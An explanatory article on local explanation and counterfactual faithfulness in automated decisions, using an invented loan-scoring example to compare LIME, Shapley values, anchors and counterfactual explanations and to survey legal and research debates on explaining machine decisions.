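# Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness as requirements for explaining automated decisions

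## The 2017 proposal and the question it answered

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or mainly by itself. The usual example is a loan refusal. A program uses a credit application to estimate how likely the applicant is to default, and the lender turns down anyone whose estimate is too high. Lenders have long used simple scoring formulas for this, but some now use machine learning, where the program derives its rules from past data. The resulting rules can be too complex for anyone, including the lender, to understand. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 54% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, and that 56% of the regulators it surveyed put opaque models and lack of explainability among the top risks.

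Local explanation and counterfactual faithfulness are two requirements for explaining automated decisions. A local explanation names the factors that mattered in one particular decision, rather than describing how the system behaves overall. An explanation is counterfactually faithful if it correctly implies how the system would decide if the facts were different. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of insufficient income, and a bookkeeping error turns out to have understated the income. If the explanation is faithful, the applicant can expect to get the loan once someone corrects the figure. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argued that these two properties capture the core of what American law already requires of people who have to explain their decisions. They wrote it for a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists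 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society.

### A loan refusal in four factors

The decision system is the model whose decision someone wants explained. Mathematically, it is a function that takes an input x, which is everything the lender feeds into it about one applicant, and returns an output, which may be a score or a yes or no. A factor is a property of the case that a person can understand and that may affect the output, such as income. Factors and inputs are often the same in lending, but they differ in other settings. For example, a system that classifies photographs takes in pixel values, which individually mean nothing to the person in the picture.

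A small invented lender makes this concrete. An applicant has four adverse factors:

- a short credit history (H);
- high credit utilisation (U), meaning that the applicant has already borrowed most of what their credit limits allow;
- a past delinquency (D), meaning a payment they missed or made late;
- many recent inquiries (I), meaning that several lenders have lately checked their credit file.

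Each letter equals 1 if the factor is adverse and 0 if it is not. The risk score is

score = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I

and the lender refuses any application that scores above 6. The product H × U equals 1 only when both factors are adverse, so a short history adds nothing by itself, and neither does high utilisation, but together they add 4. This applicant has all four factors, scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5, and does not get the loan.

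The effect sizes come from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). There they are additions to the log-odds of default, the logarithm of the chance that the applicant defaults divided by the chance that they do not, so a higher score means a higher risk of default. The paper gives no cut-off, and the threshold of 6 is added here so that the score leads to a decision. At this threshold, delinquency and inquiries without the other pair total 5.5, so the lender approves. It also approves an applicant whose only problems are a short history and high utilisation, who scores 4. It refuses an applicant exactly when they have a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two factors.

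Anyone with the formula can work that out quickly, but the applicant does not have it, and many machine-learned systems have no formula that a person could read in this way. The practical question is what the applicant, or a court, should be able to find out without such a formula.

### What people already have to explain

The working group took this up while scholars were debating whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, held that it contained no legally binding right of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kortz started with what the law expects of human decision-makers, such as judges and bank managers, and asked whether a machine could provide the same thing.

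Over more than a dozen meetings, the group examined when American law requires people to explain themselves and found the requirements inconsistent. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness. A manufacturer is liable when a badly designed product injures someone, whatever the reasons for the design, so no explanation is needed. Couples seeking a divorce once had to prove adultery, abuse or some other wrong. California dropped that requirement in 1969, and every state now lets people divorce without giving a specific reason. Some of the variation follows from policy, and the group attributed some of it to historical accident.

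Still, they saw three conditions that tend to hold when society insists on an explanation. The decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone could act on the knowledge that it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. A loan refusal meets the first two conditions, since it affects the applicant and the lender can reverse it after finding a mistake. There might be reason to suspect a mistake if the lender never looked at the applicant's credit report, or if an apparently identical applicant got the money. The conditions are matters of degree, and weaker grounds for suspicion may be enough where the harm is serious and easy to put right.

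The content of the explanations varied much less than the occasions for them. Doshi-Velez and Kortz define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. Their test of a useful one is that it lets an observer tell how far a given input determined or influenced the output. In practice it should answer at least one of these questions:

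- What were the main factors in the decision? People may want to confirm that a custody ruling took the child's interests into account, or that a criminal prosecution did not take race into account.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This matters most for information that has both proper and improper uses. The group's example, in 2017, was race in college admissions.
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may properly refuse a loan over income. It should not rely on income heavily for one applicant and lightly for another in much the same position.

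The invented lender shows how these differ. With low utilisation (U = 0), the applicant's score would drop to 5.5 and the lender would grant the loan. Without the delinquency, the score would drop only to 6.5 and the lender would still refuse. A neighbour with the same record except for low utilisation would get the loan because of that difference alone.

The request for main factors is hard to satisfy. The delinquency adds 3 of the 9.5 points, yet removing it alone would not change the decision. A short history and high utilisation add 4 points together but nothing separately, so there is no obvious way to divide those points between them. The standard is fairly lenient because an explanation need answer only one of the questions. The lender could truthfully list the delinquency as a main factor and still leave the applicant with a wrong idea of what it would take to get approval. Counterfactual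 faithfulness is the part of the proposal relevant to this problem.

### Explaining a decision without opening the system

Doshi-Velez and Kortz use "transparency" to mean a general description of how a system operates, which may include its algorithm, and "explanation" to mean the reasons behind a specific decision. The invented lender would provide transparency by publishing its formula, and an explanation by telling this applicant that lower utilisation would have secured the loan. The group compared programs with people. A court that wants to know why a manager dismissed an employee does not ask about the signals passing through the manager's neurons, and would learn nothing from them. In the group's view, a court also does not need to trace every operation inside a program to learn why it made a decision.

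Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, report an argument by Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada that an explanation gives only selected details of a system, and that only disclosure of the model itself allows proper scrutiny. The lender may be the one who selects those details. The objection seems strongest for a regulator who does not yet know what to look for. An applicant trying to understand one refusal would probably learn more from a short, accurate statement about their own case than from the full model, though they would still have to trust whoever produced the statement.

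That worry bears on another part of the proposal, the separation of the explanation system from the decision system. The decision system takes in x and returns a prediction ŷ. Its designer wants ŷ to match the actual outcome y, such as whether the applicant repays. The explanation system has to produce a rule that a person can read. The rule gives its own prediction, ỹ, which has to match ŷ rather than y, both for x and for inputs near it. If a lender's model adds risk points for something that has no bearing on repayment, a good explanation reproduces the mistake, which gives the applicant a chance to notice it. Different companies can build the two systems, and the group thought some firms might specialise in explaining the systems of others.

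An outsider can find such a rule by changing inputs and watching outputs. To learn whether gender played a role in a loan decision, the group suggested running the system on the original application and then on a copy with the gender reversed. If the outcomes differ, one can reasonably argue that gender played a role. If that role was improper, the finding is a legally sufficient explanation, though the company may also want to investigate whether bad training data or a bad algorithm was responsible. The same method can show that previous payments were the most sensitive factor for one refused applicant and insufficient income for another.

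An outsider can therefore check both properties. Varying the factors shows which of them change the output in this case, which provides the material for a local explanation. Changing the factor cited in the explanation shows whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The lender can keep its formula secret throughout, which was part of the appeal, since companies feared that a duty to explain would force them to reveal trade secrets. But the argument assumes that anyone can rerun the system and get the same result, and that the output does not change erratically with every tiny change in input.

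The gender test is easy because gender is a field on the form. Deleting the field may not stop a system from using gender, because a system can often reconstruct a person's age, gender or economic status from other data, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kortz concluded that to check whether a system is using a protected characteristic through a stand-in, someone has to collect that characteristic, and the law has to permit it. Images are even harder to test, because checking a face-recognition system for gender bias would require a second face identical to the first except in gender.

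In lawsuits, the relevant factors may emerge only after the event. If nobody recorded age, for instance, it is impossible to tell which inputs stand in for it. The group proposed both legal and practical remedies. A court can draw inferences against a party that failed to keep the information, or the two sides can, for example, agree on a substitute measure. The group would also let a system label a small proportion of its decisions "too complex" to explain. They did not specify the proportion, and a lender could use the exemption to conceal improper decisions.

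Because the two systems are separate, somebody also has to vouch for the explanation system. Here the group allowed some transparency after all. Policymakers might demand evidence of which queries the explanation system ran, or in other cases accept the designer's assurance that it was used properly. That assurance is weak protection if the designer is also the party under suspicion.

### Who should get an explanation

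Wachter and colleagues published their proposal in the same month, November 2017, and also held that one can explain a decision without looking inside the system. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have got it with £45,000. They started from the person affected, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. They wanted such explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, whether or not a human was involved.

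The Harvard group would not have gone nearly that far, because it thought explanations were burdensome to provide. Building a system that can produce explanations takes engineering effort, which is hardest on small companies, and a firm might choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. Nobody needs an explanation of a toaster's decisions, but society might accept slightly lower accuracy from a loan system in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate.

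The group thought other ways of holding a system to account were better in some settings. Encryption rests on mathematical proofs, so its users do not ask for reasons. Statistics can show that a lender approves more men than women when other things are equal, and some kinds of discrimination show up only in such aggregates. But statistics cannot establish whether a particular refusal was wrongful, which is often what the person refused wants to know.

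Doshi-Velez and Kortz concluded that AI systems should, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one humans meet, and left open a different standard for later. Part of their reason was to stop people from using AI systems to avoid giving explanations they would otherwise owe. The group noted that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, so the human standard is not especially high in that respect. A loan officer cannot decide the same application again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, but a program of the kind the group had in mind can if somebody planned for it and stored the inputs.

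## What a local explanation says

A local explanation concerns a single decision, and it should at least tell the recipient something that the output alone does not. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this minimum precise by considering all the systems that could have produced the same output. An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of them. The applicant refused by the invented lender learns nothing from "your application did not meet our criteria", because that would be true of any system that refused them. If they learn that the lender would have refused them however few inquiries were on their file, they can rule out every system in which the inquiries were decisive.

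A global description covers every case. The invented lender's rule for refusals fits in one sentence, but most real systems can't be described so briefly. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. A large tree may be too complex to understand as a whole, but people can still explain any single decision by listing the questions along its path. A factor can also matter globally but not locally. Every applicant this lender refuses has a short history, but a short history adds nothing to the score of someone with low utilisation.

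A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision was right, and an explanation can be accurate without doing that. Doshi-Velez and Kortz wrote of "reasons or justifications" as if they were one thing, but they formally require only that the explanation match what the system does. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. Their explanation of one prediction was useful because it exposed a bad reason. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

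An explanation's plausibility is separate from its accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues want explanations both to make sense to the user and to reflect the model accurately, and Fresz and colleagues likewise distinguish an explanation's correctness from its fit with what people already believe. If the invented lender blamed the refusal on low income, the applicant might well believe it, even though the formula does not use income.

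### This case, or cases like it

A "local" explanation can cover one applicant or a group of similar applicants. "The delinquency contributed 3 of your 9.5 points" covers one applicant, while "We refuse anyone with a short history, high utilisation and a past delinquency" covers that applicant and others like them. Doshi-Velez and Kortz call an explanation local because the important factors may differ from person to person, which only requires it to cover one applicant. But their test of whether the explanation matches the system on nearby inputs requires it to cover similar applicants too.

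Many explanations do not specify their neighbourhood, the set of similar cases over which they should hold. This can mislead readers, as *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows with a program that judges whether a sentence is favourable. In a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" pushes the verdict towards favourable. Someone who read an explanation reporting this might expect "not" to do the same in a sentence containing "not good", where it does the opposite.

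### A weighted approximation: LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It approximates the system around one case with a simple weighted sum:

1. Describe the case as a list of factors that can each be present or absent.
2. Make many perturbed copies of the case, switching off a random selection of factors in each.
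3. Run the decision system on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the user chooses. Closer copies count for more.
5. Find the weighted sum of factors that best matches the recorded outputs, with errors on the heavier copies counting for more. To keep the result readable, the user can cap the number of factors.

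LIME works on any model the user can run. In 2016, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

The invented lender has only 2⁴ = 16 possible copies, so LIME can use them all. If a copy's weight falls tenfold with each factor switched off, the delinquency gets 3 and the inquiries get 2.5, as in the lender's formula, because the formula simply adds those terms. It multiplies short history and high utilisation together (4 × H × U), and the best fit gives each of them about 3.6. This is because most of the copies that carry much weight still contain the other factor, so switching off either one removes the full 4 points. LIME's list therefore starts with short history and high utilisation.

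This approximation is accurate only near the applicant. It gives the applicant a score of 9.47 instead of 9.5, but someone with no adverse factors about −3.3 instead of 0. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that if a system is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring the fit on the copies and showing it to the user.

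With more factors, trying every copy becomes impractical, and using a random sample adds error. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as those of SHAP, the main alternative.

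### Dividing up the score: Shapley values

SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed it as a common framework for several earlier methods, including LIME. The calculation starts from a reference case, here an applicant with no adverse factors and a score of 0. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's values and records how much the score rises at each step. A factor's Shapley value is its average rise over all the orders in which one could do the switching:

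φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes factor i. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

Four factors can be switched on in 24 orders. The delinquency adds 3 points in all of them and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history adds 4 points if high utilisation is already switched on, and nothing otherwise. High utilisation comes before the short history in 12 of the 24 orders, so the short history adds 2 points on average. The formula gives the same answer. The sets that contain U are {U}, {U, D}, {U, I} and {U, D, I}, and their weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4 add up to 1/2, which multiplied by 4 gives 2. High utilisation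 also gets 2, by the same reasoning. The values are therefore D = 3, I = 2.5, H = 2 and U = 2, which add up to 9.5.

A notice with room for two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. A real lender might do something similar. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that gives applicants the factors with the largest Shapley values as the principal reasons for refusal. The bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues object that if the utilisation figure were wrong, such a notice would give this applicant no reason to check it.

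The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each factor one number and add the numbers up. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The numbers, plus a starting value, add up to the system's output.
- A factor that is absent from the case gets zero.
- If the system changes so that a factor contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other factors are, its number does not go down.

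These are reasonable conditions, but the theorem applies only if one number per factor is the right format. It may not be for this applicant, because "a short history and high utilisation together added 4 points" describes the formula better than "each added 2", and a list of separate numbers can't express that joint effect.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if the copies have the right weights and the fit is exact for the applicant and the reference case. With four factors, copies that keep one or three of the applicant's factors get a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two get 1/8. The weights therefore do not favour copies that resemble the applicant. Shapley values are local only in the narrower sense that they account for the gap between this applicant and the reference case. They do not describe how the lender treats similar applicants.

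### A sufficient rule: anchors

An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that practically settles the decision, whatever the other factors are. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original case, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 95%. Their algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing the candidates on sampled cases until there is enough statistical confidence that the precision is high enough. If several rules qualify, the algorithm is designed to choose the one with the widest coverage.

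For the refused applicant, a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency form an anchor with perfect precision, because together they score 7, which is over the threshold of 6 whether or not the inquiries are counted. A short history, high utilisation and many inquiries score 6.5, so they form an anchor too. Both explanations are correct, although the first omits the inquiries and the second omits the delinquency. Choosing by coverage would select whichever combination is more common among applicants. In practice the choice may be arbitrary, because the official software picks an anchor at random when several meet the criteria (*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, 2023).

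The 95% threshold also allows an anchor to have exceptions. If 96% of applicants with a short history and high utilisation also had one of the other two problems, a short history and high utilisation would qualify as an anchor by themselves, even though the lender approves applicants who have only those two problems.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. A FICO score (a widely used US credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, one anchor for a good loan also required the amount to be between $5,400 and $10,000. Each rule includes the conditions under which it holds, so a reader can tell whether it applies to another case. However, the rules do not rank their factors, and cases close to the model's decision boundary may need long rules.

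| Form of explanation | Question it answers | Result for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with a narrow neighbourhood | How much does each factor move the score, close to this case? | H and U 3.6 each, D 3, I 2.5 |
| Shapley values | How should the 9.5 points between this applicant and a clean one be shared out? | D 3, I 2.5, H 2, U 2 |
| Anchor | Which facts are enough for a refusal? | H, U and D together |

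All three results are correct. An applicant who asked for "the main reasons" could receive any of them, because that request does not specify which question to answer.

### How the settings change the answer

The same method can also give different answers for the same lender and applicant, depending on how it weights the copies. In the LIME calculation, let w be the number that multiplies a copy's weight each time one more factor is switched off. The fit then gives the short history and high utilisation 4/(1 + w) each. If all copies count equally (w = 1), each gets 2, as with Shapley values, and the delinquency and inquiries lead the list. As the neighbourhood narrows and w approaches 0, both values approach 4. Both factors overtake the inquiries when w drops below 0.6 and the delinquency when w drops below one third.

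Shapley values depend on the reference case. Suppose the lender compares this applicant with someone who has a short history but no other problems, and also scores 0. The two do not differ in history, so H = 0. Switching utilisation now always adds 4 points, and the other values become U = 4, D = 3 and I = 2.5. A two-reason notice would name utilisation and the delinquency.

The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable reference profile set at the 75th percentile of each input, though they also discussed using the closest point on the boundary between approval and refusal. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near that boundary, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them. This seems sensible, but it can leave more than one reference to choose from. The invented lender would approve an otherwise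 identical applicant with either low utilisation or a long history, and either change alone gives a score of 5.5. The explanation attributes the whole difference to utilisation if the reference is the applicant with low utilisation, and to history if it is the one with a long history.

Someone also has to decide what it means for a factor to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes between replacing a missing factor with values from the reference and replacing it with whatever is typical given the factors already known. If most people with short histories also have high utilisation, then under the second approach a short history raises the expected score before utilisation is included. The two approaches agree only if the factors are statistically independent, which they rarely are in credit data. Lundberg and Lee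 defined SHAP values using the second approach, but suggested assuming independence to make the calculation easier.

The ranking of the features also depends on whether the explanation is of the score or of the decision. In each of the 24 orders, approval turns into refusal at exactly one step. That step is the short history in 10 orders, high utilisation in 10, the delinquency in 2 and the inquiries in 2, so the Shapley values for the refusal are 5/12 each for history and utilisation and 1/12 each for the other two. This reverses the ranking for the score, although the method, reference case and applicant are the same.

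### How much methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree on real data. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one of the 25 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which factors came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

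The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared factor to be in the same position. For the refused applicant, narrow LIME and the Shapley values for the score have a feature agreement of zero at k = 2, because one puts H and U first and the other puts D and I first.

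They then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. Two of the datasets were records about people. One had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, labelled by COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The other, German Credit, had twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model.

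Sampling error probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used far more samples than usual or kept sampling until the results settled. If anything, some of the measures understate the problem. On the COMPAS data, feature agreement could not fall below 60%, because the researchers compared the top five of seven factors and any two such lists share at least three. LIME and KernelSHAP did agree closely on images divided into patches, where their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

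In a further study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen practitioners and academics and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Fresz and colleagues recommend using several methods to help spot errors, but acknowledge that there is no established way to resolve conflicts between them.

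Studies of credit data found similar results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model, combining the results over many cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 that could easily be due to chance. LIME's top factor, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The paper advises against averaging the two rankings because the result would not represent a consensus. On German Credit, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and checking account status. For other factors, the methods sometimes disagreed on the size or even the direction of the effect.

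Explanations can also differ because the systems do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used the same method, SHAP, to compare pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the top three factors, and 8% had none of the three in common. Two lenders can refuse the same person for different reasons, so this disagreement is not a fault in SHAP. An explanation therefore describes one lender's model rather than giving a general account of what is wrong with the application.

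Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because each result has meaning only relative to the choices behind it. They want researchers to report those choices and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. The loan example supports this, since every conflict in it disappears once someone states the question. But a result can also be inaccurate, for instance if LIME uses too few copies or fits them poorly. Without a readable formula, it is hard to tell whether two results conflict for this reason or because the methods measure different things. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that SHAP and LIME responded differently when numerical values such as age were grouped into bands, but its experiment could not determine why. The cause might have been that LIME measures a slope, that it was fitting a straight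 line to a function that moves in steps, or just that its results are noisier.

These choices also give a lender considerable freedom over which reasons to report. In a two-reason notice, the invented lender could truthfully name the delinquency and the inquiries, utilisation and the delinquency, or a short history and high utilisation, by changing the reference case or by explaining the decision instead of the score. An applicant who sees only the two reasons cannot tell which comparison produced them. The wording "Compared with someone who has none of these problems, your past delinquency added 3 points to your risk score" would make the comparison clear, but the applicant still would not know whether they would have got the loan without the delinquency.

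## What counterfactual faithfulness requires

The applicant would still not have got the loan without the delinquency. Changing one factor at a time gives these results, with the lender refusing any score above 6:

| Factor changed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency (D) | 6.5 | Refused |
| Many recent inquiries (I) | 7 | Refused |
| Short history (H) | 5.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation (U) | 5.5 | Approved |

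The two-reason notice based on Shapley values lists the delinquency and the inquiries, neither of which is worth correcting alone. It omits the two factors that are each worth correcting alone. Suppose the delinquency belongs to a stranger with the same name. An applicant who relies on the notice will get the record corrected, apply again and be refused again. The notice has some use, because clearing both problems brings the score down to 4, but a reader could not work that out from it.

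The notice misleads only readers who take "main reasons" to mean that fixing one of them will help. No one can judge whether an explanation is counterfactually faithful until they settle what it implies about how the decision would differ if the application were changed.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Doshi-Velez and Kortz define counterfactual faithfulness in both words and symbols. The verbal definition requires an explanation to be causal, so someone refused because of their income can reasonably expect approval if their income rises. An explanation is only expected to apply to related situations. In a malpractice case, an explanation about a frail, elderly patient may apply to a similar but less frail patient, but nobody would expect it to apply to a young cancer patient.

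The explanation is a rule whose prediction ỹ must equal the system's output ŷ when the input x changes slightly. This version is easy to measure because an inspector can run both on altered copies of an application, count how often they agree, and pick out the cases where they do not.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat the formal and verbal definitions as the same idea, but an explanation can satisfy the formal one and fail the verbal one. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would approve them at £45,000. If a "small change" is anything up to £5,000, the lender refuses every copy of the applicant with an income in that range. A rule that refuses everyone therefore agrees with the lender perfectly, although it names no cause. "Refuse anyone who earns less than £60,000" also passes, but it would lead the applicant to aim £15,000 too high. "Refuse anyone whose surname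 has fewer than twenty letters" passes too, if the applicant's surname is of ordinary length.

The reverse can also happen. "Your high utilisation was decisive" is true of the invented lender, since low utilisation would have secured the loan. Stated as a rule, it becomes "refuse anyone with high utilisation", which matches the lender on the original application and three of the four copies in the table, but fails on the copy with a long history, which the lender would approve. "Refuse anyone with a short history and high utilisation" matches the lender on all five, and is wrong only for a copy two changes away, with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries.

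### Repairing the formal definition

One partial repair is to widen the neighbourhood until it includes both outcomes. If the copies run up to £50,000, the rule that always refuses is wrong from £45,000 upwards. But if they are spread evenly between £25,000 and £50,000, it still matches the lender's decision 80% of the time. A high rate of agreement therefore means little unless someone compares it with the rate for a rule that ignores the application.

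Another option is to forbid empty explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sets out nine conditions that a method for producing counterfactuals might meet. One of them, Non-Triviality, excludes explanations that cite nothing, which handles the rule that always refuses but not the one about surnames. A stronger condition, Sceptical Validity, handles both. It requires the decision to change whenever all the cited facts change, to any new values, and everything else stays the same.

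An explanation also implies that the factors it rules out do not matter, and a definition of faithfulness can include a test of this too. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) does so for a program that identifies the emotion in a face and explains its answer by naming facial movements. Removing a movement that the explanation treats as a cause must shift the program's score for that emotion in the expected direction by at least a set margin, while removing an irrelevant movement must leave the score unchanged. Training penalises both kinds of failure.

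Some recent definitions are less demanding. *Vision* (2026) defines counterfactual faithfulness as the average distance between the system's outputs before and after a change in the explanatory variables:

Δ = E[ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ]

Here f is the system and x′ is the changed copy of x. If large changes in the variables an explanation cites barely change the output, the system hardly uses those variables. But the formula doesn't include the change that the explanation predicted, so a shift in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction. The formula also averages over many cases, so it can hide a wrong explanation for an individual applicant.

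A reasonable requirement for explaining a single decision is that the explanation state which changes would alter the decision and which would not, over a stated range of cases that includes both outcomes, and that the system behave as the explanation says. A refused loan applicant might then read: "With low credit utilisation, you would have got the loan. Removing the delinquency alone would have made no difference."

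### When either of two factors is enough

Suppose an insurer's program adds a surcharge for any driver who has a speeding conviction or has caused an accident, and one driver has done both. Either factor alone would trigger the surcharge, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. A test that changes one factor at a time would therefore wrongly indicate that neither mattered.

The problem also affects legal tests. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination, which describes the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. Applied literally to this driver, that test would find no cause for the surcharge.

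The applicant's delinquency and inquiries are a pair of the same kind, since either is enough for a refusal given a short history and high utilisation. The table above is accurate but incomplete, because it makes both factors look irrelevant even though changing them together would reverse the decision. The remedy is to change sets of factors as well as single ones. The smallest sets that turn this refusal into an approval are the short history alone, the high utilisation alone, and the delinquency together with the inquiries.

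Amgoud and Cooper call a set of facts like this a necessary reason, meaning that the decision would have been different if none of them had held. The driver's only necessary reason is the conviction and the accident together. A sufficient reason, in their terms, is a set of new facts that would change the decision, such as an income of $35,000 instead of $20,000.

The distinction hardly matters for yes-or-no factors, since each can change in only one way, but it matters once a factor can take several values. In one example, a program chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach if the day is hot, the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. "If it had not been freezing, the choice would have been different" would be true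 if the day had been hot instead, but false if it had been mild. Changing the friend's tastes, or both the tastes and the weather, does not guarantee a different outing either, so this decision has no necessary reason.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can supply a necessary reason for every decision. They still think people will prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because a single short reason can cover many possible changes. Nearly all the existing methods they reviewed instead produce specific replacement values that would reverse the decision in the case at hand. This is a good reason for an explanation to state the new value, as in "with an income of £45,000", as well as the factor.

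### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual faithfulness is a property that any explanation can have or lack. A counterfactual explanation is a kind of statement, to which Wachter and colleagues gave a standard form: the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values while the rest stayed the same, it would have returned p′.

Wachter and colleagues adapted counterfactual explanation from a theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They were interested in a related statement: if q were false, this person would not believe p. When that statement is true, q explains the person's belief in p, even if q is a bad reason for it. If someone trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, it is accurate to give that as the reason, whatever one thinks of astrology.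 Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes what a lender's model responds to, even if the model is wrong about who repays.

To find a counterfactual explanation, a computer searches for an altered input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is large if the system's output for x′ misses y′, and d measures how far x′ is from the original case. The number λ sets how much a miss counts. In practice the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues started the search from several random points and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

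The outcome depends heavily on d. They recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the factors k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people's values for factor k typically lie from the median. Changes therefore cost less in factors that vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most factors untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

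One test of this method used data about American law students. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from a student's earlier grade-point average, LSAT entrance exam score, and race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. The search then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, it returned races such as 0.3. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, it returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the recommended distance, it returned usable answers, such as an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39.

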